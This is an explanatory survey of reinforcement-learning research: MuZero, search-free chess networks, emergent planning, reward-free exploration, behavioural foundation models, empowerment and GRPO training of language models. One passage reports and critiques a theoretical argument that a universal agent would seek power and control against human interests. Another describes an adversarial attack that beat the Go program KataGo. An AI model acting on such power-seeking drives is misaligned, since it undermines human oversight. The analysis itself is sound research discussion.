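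The search can therefore do things that the rules forbid. MuZero checks the legality of moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree it could try an illegal move, but it soon learns to give such moves almost no probability because none occur in the games it trains on. It can also search past checkmate, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from the screen and beat the best earlier program, which had no model of the game, on 42 of them. Video games had been difficult for planners because each image contains thousands of numbers (27,648 in MuZero's input), and earlier models used much of their capacity to predict details that did not affect the score.

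### Which details a model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of when such omissions are harmless. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of value functions. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to Π and V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Here T_π v is the result of updating every state once under the first model. Each state's new value is the average of r + γv(s′) when policy π chooses the action. T̃_π v is the same calculation under the second model. If the two are always equal, a planner that uses only these policies and value functions will get the same answers from either model.

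Suppose a robot opens a door that leads to a red room half the time and a blue room the other half. A simplified model predicts that the door always leads to a green room. Opening the door earns no reward, and the discount rate is 0.9.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Value of opening the door, true model | Value of opening the door, simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 × (4 + 8) / 2 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
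| With a charger in the red room | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 × (10 + 8) / 2 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |

With the original values, the simplified model is always wrong about the room but still gives the correct value for opening the door. Once someone puts a charger in the red room, its value for opening the door is wrong too.

As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. With only a few value functions, however, many models are still equivalent. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has 39,600 independent entries. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula by which as many as 36,000 of them can remain free when a model must give the right updates for ten value functions under every policy.

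This freedom matters most when a model is too small to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited size on simple tasks such as moving between rooms and catching a falling object. Some models learned to predict the next state accurately, and others learned to give the right updates. The second kind led to better policies, especially when the models were very small. Grimm and colleagues see MuZero as an application of the same principle, though they admit this leaves out many details of how MuZero works.

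The goal can therefore determine what an agent models as well as where it searches. This loses some of the flexibility that planning on the spot gives an agent when its goal changes, because a model trained only to predict values for one reward may leave out facts that matter for a new one.

### Playing with less search, or none

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured how well real networks play when they look only one move ahead, or not at all. In its tournament, AlphaZero and Leela played with their usual search, limited to 400 simulations per move, and also with parts of their networks alone. The policy network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, and the value network picks the move that leads to the position it scores highest.

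| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network, so the version with search would be expected to score about 94% in a match against the version without it. But Leela's value network without search came within about 50 Elo points of AlphaZero with search, so better values can make up for a good deal of searching.

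Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained a new network to play without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second, which produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays by rating each legal move and picking the best. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

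The network still depended on search, because Stockfish had done the equivalent of 8,864 days of it to label the data. The network was also much weaker than Stockfish, with 2299 points in the tournament to Stockfish's 2711. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, aims for playing strength instead of imitating a search, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that its networks play better than theirs with less computation.

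Without search, the transformer sometimes failed to finish games it had already won. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five, and on the next move it might have switched to another plan. Sutton and Barto's maze robot, whose reward was undiscounted, had the same problem. Ruoss and colleagues fixed it in the transformer by letting Stockfish choose when several moves were almost certain to win.

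How much search helps also depends on the task. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its thinking time rose to 10 seconds a move, a hundred times what it had in training. It matched AlphaZero's search, which used the real rules, throughout. In Atari games, it gained only a little from extra simulations and nothing after about 100, perhaps because its model was less accurate there. It still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

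Search was more important while MuZero was learning those games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained versions of it on Ms. Pac-Man, and the ones that searched more during training learned faster and scored higher. Another version, which learned its values without a model or search, ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned effectively even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. So a policy that plays well without search may have gained much of its skill from search during training. Labiosa and Hanna's agent similarly stopped planning after its fast policy had learned from its plans.

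### Planning that nobody programmed

An agent can also learn to plan without being given a search procedure or a separate model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned to do this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. The designers gave the agent a neural network that does several rounds of computation before each move, and trained it by reward alone.

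Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate.

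A classifier might pick up information that the agent doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the agent's internal activity directly. In levels with a short path and a long one, they added signals that marked the short path as unused and pointed toward the long one. The most successful version made the agent take the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for signals in random directions. A similar test with routes for boxes succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

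Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of the network act as maps of the board, each marking the squares where a box or the agent should move in a particular direction. Connections between the maps extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. Walls produce negative signals that travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, letting another route take over. The connections encode how each move changes a position, so this supposedly model-free agent has learned part of a model.

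The researchers used this knowledge to improve the agent. It had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but when they made the connections that extend routes 40% stronger, it solved a level 40 squares wide.

These results give some support to the argument in "Reward is enough" that an agent will develop planning if planning earns it more reward. The network's layout made planning easier to develop, because its internal maps match the squares of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

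### When the learned values are wrong

All of these agents plan to maximise an estimate of the return, and choosing the highest estimate tends to favour overestimates. Suppose three moves each have a true value of 0.5, but the network rates them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The program will prefer the third because the network overrates it. Search offers some protection, since it spends the most time on the moves that look best and is therefore more likely to reveal that one of them is bad. But this works only if the network evaluates the later positions correctly. If it makes the same mistake about all of them, more search won't correct it.

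The search can also miss a good move that the network underrates. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 0.1%, and another move keeps an average value of 0.6. If untried moves start with a value of zero, the selection formula leads the search to first try the best move after about 55,000 simulations. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games. At the speed of its match with Stockfish, AlphaZero would try the move in about a second if it were available in the current position. Several moves deeper, where each position gets far fewer visits, AlphaZero might never try it.

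Even a very strong network can misjudge a simple position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mistake to parts of the network that gave too much weight to defending a pawn. A search like AlphaZero's would probably correct this within a few simulations, because it uses the rules of chess to recognise checkmate as a win. MuZero's search would still depend on its network having learned that checkmate ends the game.

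Go has produced a more serious failure, which search does not reliably correct. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a learned network with tree search much as AlphaZero does. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it could no longer be saved. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to win without a computer's help during the games.

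KataGo's values were wrong for positions of this kind because self-play had rarely produced them. Its reward was correct, since losing the ring meant losing the game. Further training on such positions protected KataGo against the original attack. But when members of the same group tested three kinds of defence in 2024, newly trained opponents beat all of them.

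## Exploring and acting without a reward

KataGo evaluated rings of stones incorrectly because playing to win had rarely led it to such positions. An agent with one fixed reward can usually perform well despite such gaps in what it has learned, but an agent that will be given its reward later cannot determine which gaps are harmless.

### Exploring first and learning the goal later

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience such an agent needs. In an exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of fixed-length episodes and observes states but no rewards. In a planning phase, it can no longer act. Someone gives it a reward, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible, and it must use its records to find a policy whose expected return is within a small margin, ε, of the best. The same records must work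 for every reward. This would suit designers who adjust a reward many times before they get the behaviour they want, since starting again after each change wastes experience.

The method has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, make up a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. Use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward as often as possible.
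2. Pick one of these policies at random, run it for an episode and record what happens. Repeat many times. When a policy gets to its target, it acts at random, so that the records cover every action there.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurred.
4. When the real reward arrives, plan with the estimated model, for example by value iteration.

The agent therefore explores without a task, but it still learns by maximising rewards. In the corridor, with 21 tiles and 20 steps, it would need 420 made-up rewards.

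Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent can ignore a state if even the policy most likely to reach it would seldom do so, because a reward there could add very little to the return. Without a reward, the agent can ignore a state only if it is hard to reach, so on the racetrack it would have to learn about most of the 9,115 reachable states instead of concentrating on the 599 relevant ones.

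### What it costs not to know the reward

With S states and A actions, the method needs a number of episodes that grows as S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of the horizon. Learning for one known reward takes a number that grows as SA/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the extra factor of S. With 1,000 states, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give 200 million episodes instead of 200,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the horizon.

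Suppose pressing a button sends a robot to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely, and the robot has pressed it 10,000 times. If it knows that 500 of the rooms have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, it only has to estimate the average reward after a press, and it will typically be off by about 0.005. If it doesn't know the reward, it has to estimate a separate probability for each room. Each estimate will typically be off by only about 0.0003, but if someone then put a reward of 1 in exactly those rooms whose probabilities the robot has overestimated, the errors would add up and the robot would overestimate the average reward by about 0.13. Reducing this error to 0.005 would take about 600 times as many presses.

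The proof uses a world with such buttons in a number of places proportional to S. Any of these places may be where the agent has to choose well, depending on the reward. An agent that doesn't know the reward must therefore learn about roughly S destinations from each of roughly S places.

Exploring once for all rewards can still take fewer episodes overall than exploring afresh for each one. Again leaving out constants and the horizon, this happens after about 1,000 rewards. Jin and colleagues leave open whether an agent could explore less if it only had to be ready for a few rewards fixed in advance.

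### Where the extra cost disappears

The factor of S applies when the agent has to learn about every state separately, but in most large problems, similar states behave in similar ways. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies *linear* decision processes, in which a list of *d* known features describes each combination of state and action. The probability of each next state and the reward are both weighted sums of these features. The agent doesn't know the weights, but what it learns about them in one state helps it in others, even if there are infinitely many.

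One method explores without a reward and needs a number of episodes that grows as d²/ε². An agent that knows its single reward from the start provably needs the same growth in the worst case, so not knowing the reward doesn't increase the number of episodes required, except possibly by factors that depend on the horizon.

The penalty disappears because learning for a single reward already takes so many trials. In the problem used for the proof, the agent chooses a direction in a space with *d* dimensions and then tosses a coin. The better its direction matches a hidden one, the more likely it is to win. Each coordinate of the hidden direction changes the chance of winning by only about ε/√d. With 100 dimensions and ε at 0.1, that change is 0.01, which takes roughly 10,000 tosses to detect. Checking all 100 coordinates takes about a million tosses, or d²/ε². Wagenmaker and colleagues prove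 that no better way of choosing directions avoids this. They also show that the problem is just as hard when the agent knows the reward exactly and is uncertain only about where its actions lead.

The two results are compatible. A world without shared features is a linear one with a separate feature for each state-action pair, so 1,000 states and two actions give a *d* of 2,000. An agent that knows its reward can do much better than d²/ε² in such a world, because each feature gives information about only one state. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this improvement is impossible in the hardest linear problems with the same *d*.

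Both results are about how many samples of experience an agent needs, and they leave out computation. They show when a reward reduces what the agent has to find out, but not how many futures it has to evaluate afterwards. In both methods, the agent still has to plan again for each reward it is given.

### Agents that take a goal after training

Some newer agents, called *behavioural foundation models*, also do most of this planning in advance. They train without a task and can start on one as soon as they receive its reward.

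An agent can separate what a policy will lead to from how good that is. It learns a list of features for each state, φ(s), and assumes that any reward is a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z, where z is the list of weights. It also learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature it expects after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy. The value of the action is then ψ(s, a)·z.

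Suppose the features of a simulated human body are its forward speed and the height of its head. Running yields a discounted total of 8 for speed and 5 for height, while crawling yields 3 and 1. If the reward is speed minus height, running is worth 3 and crawling 2. If it is speed minus twice the height, running is worth −2 and crawling 1. The agent can switch from running to crawling without simulating either again. In practice, a neural network learns these totals for a continuous range of policies, one for each z.

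To set a task, the designer supplies the rewards for a sample of states, and linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce them. The agent then follows the policy for those weights.

The agent trains without real rewards, practising instead on made-up ones whose feature weights are usually drawn at random. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that most random rewards make poor practice. An agent's body and surroundings allow only certain kinds of behaviour, and random weights usually have little to do with the differences between those behaviours. All policies then earn nearly the same return, so the agent can hardly tell which is better. If the number of features grows from 50 to 500 while the total variation in behaviour stays the same, the average variance between policies' returns falls to a tenth. Bendib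 and colleagues instead chose weights that matched stretches of recorded behaviour, which raised scores on new tasks by 20% on average.

How close these agents come to specialists depends on the body they control. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained fully on each task, in tests on a standard set of simulated control tasks. A humanoid body is harder to control. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Meta Motivo to control a humanoid with 69 action settings, and tested it on 45 rewards for movements such as jumping and walking. They compared it with TD3, a standard learning algorithm that they trained from scratch for each reward, and with a planner that used the true simulator as its model.

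| Method | Preparation for each new reward | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Full training | 249.7 |
| Planner with the true simulator | Planning during the episode | 178.5 |
| Meta Motivo, larger version | Regression only | 179.9 |
| Meta Motivo, standard version | Regression only | 151.7 |

The standard version of Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's performance, and the larger one reached 72%. When Tirinzoni and colleagues included tests of reaching poses and copying movements, the standard version averaged 73.4% of the performance of the best specialised methods. It took about 12 seconds to run a 300-step episode, including the regression, while the planner took at least 30 minutes. These times exclude training Meta Motivo, a step the planner didn't need.

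Unlike a purely goalless agent, Meta Motivo also had help from about 29 hours of recorded human movement, which it had to stay close to during training. It still struggles with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as ones on the ground. The recordings may have helped it move more like a person, which the stated reward didn't measure. Although TD3 was better at maximising that reward, fifty people who watched clips of both agents judged that they completed the reward tasks about equally often. The viewers found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of the comparisons and TD3 in 4%.

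One reason these agents fall short of specialists is that their features can't express every reward. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features by having the agent predict the features of the next state. The features of different states became more alike during training, which reduced the range of rewards the agent could represent. With a penalty for this similarity, the method matched or beat more complicated ones. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026), a method that learns the features more accurately improved performance on new tasks by 24% on average.

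The regression can also go wrong when only a few of the sampled states have a high reward, because the weights that fit best overall may get those few badly wrong. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove that the loss of return is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward multiplied by the difference between how often the chosen policy and the best policy visit each state. A wrong reward therefore does no harm if it leads to the right behaviour. Tu and colleagues adjust the weights so that the reconstructed reward of high-reward states stays well above that of other states. This improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks without changing the agent. With one type of agent, the success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another.

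Practice on the real task also helps. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that searching for better weights over a few tens of episodes raises performance by 10% to 40%.

All these methods assume that someone can label a sample of states with rewards. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that this is impossible when the reward is, say, a user's reaction, which the agent sees only after it has acted. The agent then has to explore again to find out what its task is. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, have the agent track which weights are still plausible and act on an optimistic choice among them. It can identify a new reward and perform well on it within a handful of episodes, because it has already learned how to behave for each set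 of weights and only has to find out which set applies.

### Empowerment

The agents described so far prepare for a goal that someone will give them later. Other researchers have designed agents that never receive a goal and act to keep their options open.

One way to measure an agent's options is *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that its actions can carry about the state it will be in some number of steps later. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* gives the formal definition, which for a sequence of *k* actions is:

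empowerment = max I(actions; state after k steps)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one learns about the actions by seeing the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

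Suppose a robot can try to move north, south, east or west, and stays where it is if a wall is in the way. In a dead end, three of the four moves fail, so after one move the robot is either on the same tile or on the one open tile next to it. Two outcomes give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. At a crossroads, all four moves lead to different tiles, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Position | Tiles after one move | Empowerment | Tiles after two moves | Empowerment |
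|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Straight corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Crossroads | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |

The maximum in the definition matters in the dead end, where the robot gets the full bit by moving out half the time. If it chose its four moves with equal probability, it would stay put three times out of four, and its moves would carry only 0.81 bits.

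Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent can control. If a fault made the robot leave the crossroads in a random direction whatever it tried to do, it could still end up on any of four tiles, but its empowerment would be zero.

An agent that follows this measure moves to the most empowered state within reach and tends to stay there. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent in a grid world simulating a building, where it had to eat to keep moving. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. Given a cart with a pole hinged to it, the agent kept the pole near upright, because from there a small push can send the pole either way. It looked five steps ahead in the grid world and only three with the cart. The computation needed grows quickly as the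 agent looks further ahead, and calculating the measure exactly is generally infeasible in large worlds.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues want agents that use their options as well as having them. Their *maximum occupancy principle* holds that an agent should act so as to pass through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible over its future. The return for a path τ is:

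R(τ) = −Σₜ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ | sₜ)^α p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action it took, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the state that followed. The weights α and β set how much variety in actions and in outcomes adds to the reward. The negative logarithm of a probability grows as the probability shrinks, so unlikely actions and outcomes earn more. With α at 1 and β at 0, a robot that picks one of four moves at random earns −ln(1/4), or about 1.39, at each step, while one that always makes the same move earns nothing.

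The expected value of this return is the discounted sum of the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of the agent's actions and their results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only smooth measure that gives rarer events more weight and adds up across steps. Because it adds up, the values obey a Bellman equation, and a form of value iteration finds them.

An agent that maximises variety mostly avoids dying or getting stuck, because it would then have only one thing it could do and its future would be worth zero. Suppose that three of a robot's four moves lead to open floor, where it will always have four safe moves, and the fourth sends it down the stairs, where it will lie still for ever. With γ at 0.9, the open floor is worth ln 4 / (1 − 0.9), about 13.9. Under the best policy, the probability of each move is proportional to e^(γv), where v is the value of the state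 it leads to. Each safe move therefore has a weight of 262,144, and the fall has a weight of 1. The robot chooses the three safe moves equally often and falls about once in 786,000 such choices, while a purely random robot would fall once in four.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran several simulations:

- *Four rooms with food.* The agent loses energy with each step and has to eat. It visited all four rooms, and went straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food stayed near one food source most of the time, and a random walker starved before it had seen much of the building.
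- *A cat and a mouse.* The agent is a mouse whose food is in a corner. It often lured the cat round an obstacle and then slipped away to eat, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse with a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive learned the same trick, but went clockwise up to 90% of the time.
- *A pole on a cart.* The run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees. The agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for staying alive held it nearly still.
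- *A pet behind a fence.* The agent can open the fence with a lever, and the pet wanders at random. When variety in outcomes counted as much as variety in actions, the agent left the fence open almost all the time. When outcomes counted for nothing, the fence was open about half the time.
- *A four-legged robot.* The agent learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward for doing so, and headed for food when it was about to starve.

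To make the comparisons fairer, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added enough random actions to the reward-maximising agents that they survived about as long as the variety-seeking ones. An agent built to seek variety should still show more of it than one built to eat or survive, so the more interesting result is that purposeful behaviour, such as going for food, appeared without a reward for it. But this depended on the designers' decisions that the robot would "die" if its body touched the ground and that the mouse would starve without food. The researchers acknowledge that energy levels and fatal states are critical to the interesting behaviour. A designer can specify what the robot should avoid by ending its life when it falls, just as they could by rewarding it for standing.

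Seeking variety has its own risks. When one of the four rooms moved the agent at random, a short-sighted agent with a high β spent much time there because the results of its actions were unpredictable. Agents that looked further ahead avoided the room, since they couldn't count on getting food from inside it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations of their surroundings. In the paper's comparison, agents that sought empowerment tended to stay at a single food source.

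### Is this still a reward?

One could reply that these agents do maximise a reward, and differ only in generating it themselves. Much of the mathematics supports this. The maximum occupancy principle has a discounted return, a value function and a Bellman equation. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, a review of such theories, writes the principle as a reward function whose expected value agents maximise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues refer to an "intrinsic, immediate reward" at each step. To train the four-legged robot, they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that already included a bonus for varied actions, and set the ordinary reward to zero.

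They object only to *extrinsic* rewards, which they define as those that depend on neither the agent's policy nor the probabilities of its transitions. The reward hypothesis is about rewards like the 10 and 4 for reaching a charger, which stay the same however the robot behaves. But under the maximum occupancy principle, the same move from the same tile earns 1.39 if the robot chose it at random from four moves, and nothing if the robot was certain to make it.

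No fixed reward can reproduce this preference. If a fixed reward made all four moves equally good on every tile, always going left would be as good as choosing at random. With any fixed reward, at least one optimal policy involves no randomness, whereas under the maximum occupancy principle the best policy stays random even when the agent has nothing left to learn. The principle violates the independence axiom, because tossing a coin between left and right is better than being certain to go either way, even though the two certainties are equally good. Adding memory to the state doesn't help here, although it did allow a reward to express the goal of always moving in the same direction.

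Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the information a whole sequence of actions carries about a whole path is not the sum of the information at each step, so empowerment measured this way can't be written as a return. But the empowerment of a single position is a number. In a building that never changes, a designer could calculate it for every tile and use it as an ordinary reward, giving the robot 1 for each step it spent in a dead end and 2 for each step at a crossroads. If someone locked a door, the designer would have to recalculate the numbers.

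The reply is therefore right that these agents rank futures when they plan. The maximum occupancy principle even keeps the additive form that lets an agent merge futures and reuse its calculations. But the reply is wrong if it means that every such agent could have been given a suitable fixed reward instead.

### Empowerment in a universal agent

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, published in 2025, argues for a connection in the other direction, from maximising reward to keeping options open. It starts from a version of Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions, and adds a term to its objective. The agent chooses the action that maximises

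Q(a) − λ ln[π∗(a) / ζ(a)]

where Q(a) is the return it expects after action *a*, π∗ is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and λ sets the weight of the added term. On average, the term penalises the gap between what the agent expects to do and what it would be best to do. The paper shows that the same gap appears, with a minus sign, in *variational empowerment*, an approximation that researchers use when they can't calculate empowerment exactly. As the agent learns to predict the optimal policy, the gap closes and its variational empowerment rises.

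The paper concludes that a universal agent would seek power for two reasons. The first, already given in earlier work, is that an agent with more resources can usually earn more reward. The second, the paper argues, is that the agent would have a drive to keep control of its surroundings, even when this brought no immediate gain in reward. The paper warns that this drive could conflict with human interests.

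The argument is purely theoretical, and the mathematics gives limited support to that conclusion. Setting λ to zero removes the added term and gives back the original Self-AIXI. Variational empowerment also has two parts, empowerment itself and the gap between the policies, and the agent's objective includes only the gap. If a robot sits in a dead end because staying is the best action, and correctly predicts that it will stay, it has no gap left to close. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, and the added term gives it no reason to leave for the crossroads.

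## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

Behavioural foundation models learn many kinds of behaviour before anyone gives them a task, and language models are now trained in a similar order. A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this second stage *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes it as standard for improving mathematical reasoning.

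The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible futures are the possible continuations of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations just 100 tokens long, and a solution to a hard problem may take thousands of tokens. Training therefore samples a small number of continuations and makes the successful ones more likely.

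### One update in numbers

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its language models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without studying worked solutions in between. For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 attempts, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
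2. A program scores the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. There is also a reward for laying out the answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.
4. It makes the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt an *advantage*:

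Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a correct attempt has a stronger effect when correct attempts are rare.

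Training then adjusts the language model to increase this quantity, averaged over many problems:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (min[ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢ)

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i now, divided by its probability when the language model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. DeepSeek used each batch of 8,192 attempts for 16 updates, so the later updates used attempts written by a slightly older version of the model, and the limit keeps the two versions from becoming too different. Dᵢ measures the distance from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

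Suppose the language model tackles a problem either by factorising, which always works, or by guessing, which never does. It factorises with probability 0.25. The model has a score for each method and chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. If 4 of the 16 attempts factorise, the formula raises the score for factorising by 0.433 times the learning rate and lowers the score for guessing by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the probability of factorising rises from 0.25 to 0.284. If the share of attempts that factorise always matched the current probability, about 20 such updates would raise that probability to 0.9.

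A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and training credits every token in a successful attempt, including any mistakes. This misplaced credit tends to cancel out over many attempts, as it does for AlphaZero's blunders in games it went on to win.

The group's average reward is a rough estimate of the problem's value under the current policy. DeepSeek's method, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, saves computation by using this average instead of training a separate neural network to estimate values, as an earlier algorithm did. But if every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, all 16 attempts fail about 19% of the time. With a chance of 0.1%, they all fail 98% of the time. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical difficulty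 and notes that one well-known method drops problems without a successful attempt. The corridor robot had the same trouble before it found a charger. A language model can get past this only because training to predict text has already made some correct solutions fairly likely.

Over 10,400 updates, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach before answering. This resembles the Sokoban agent's planning, since nobody rewarded the checking itself.

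### Better with one attempt, worse with many

It is tempting to conclude that the language model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the *base version*, the language model before reward training, many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

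pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1. After training, it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base version, average pass@k | Trained version, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.495 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained version succeeds more than four times as often. With seven or more, the base version does better, because it will eventually solve both problems, while the trained version can solve only one.

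*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) reports test results for a very similar pair of AIME problems. A base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After reward training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base versions caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base version with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, average success with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success with 256 attempts steadily fell.

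A model that attempts a mathematics problem many times can guess the right answer by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base version's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in programming, where a program has to pass every test, and the results there were similar.

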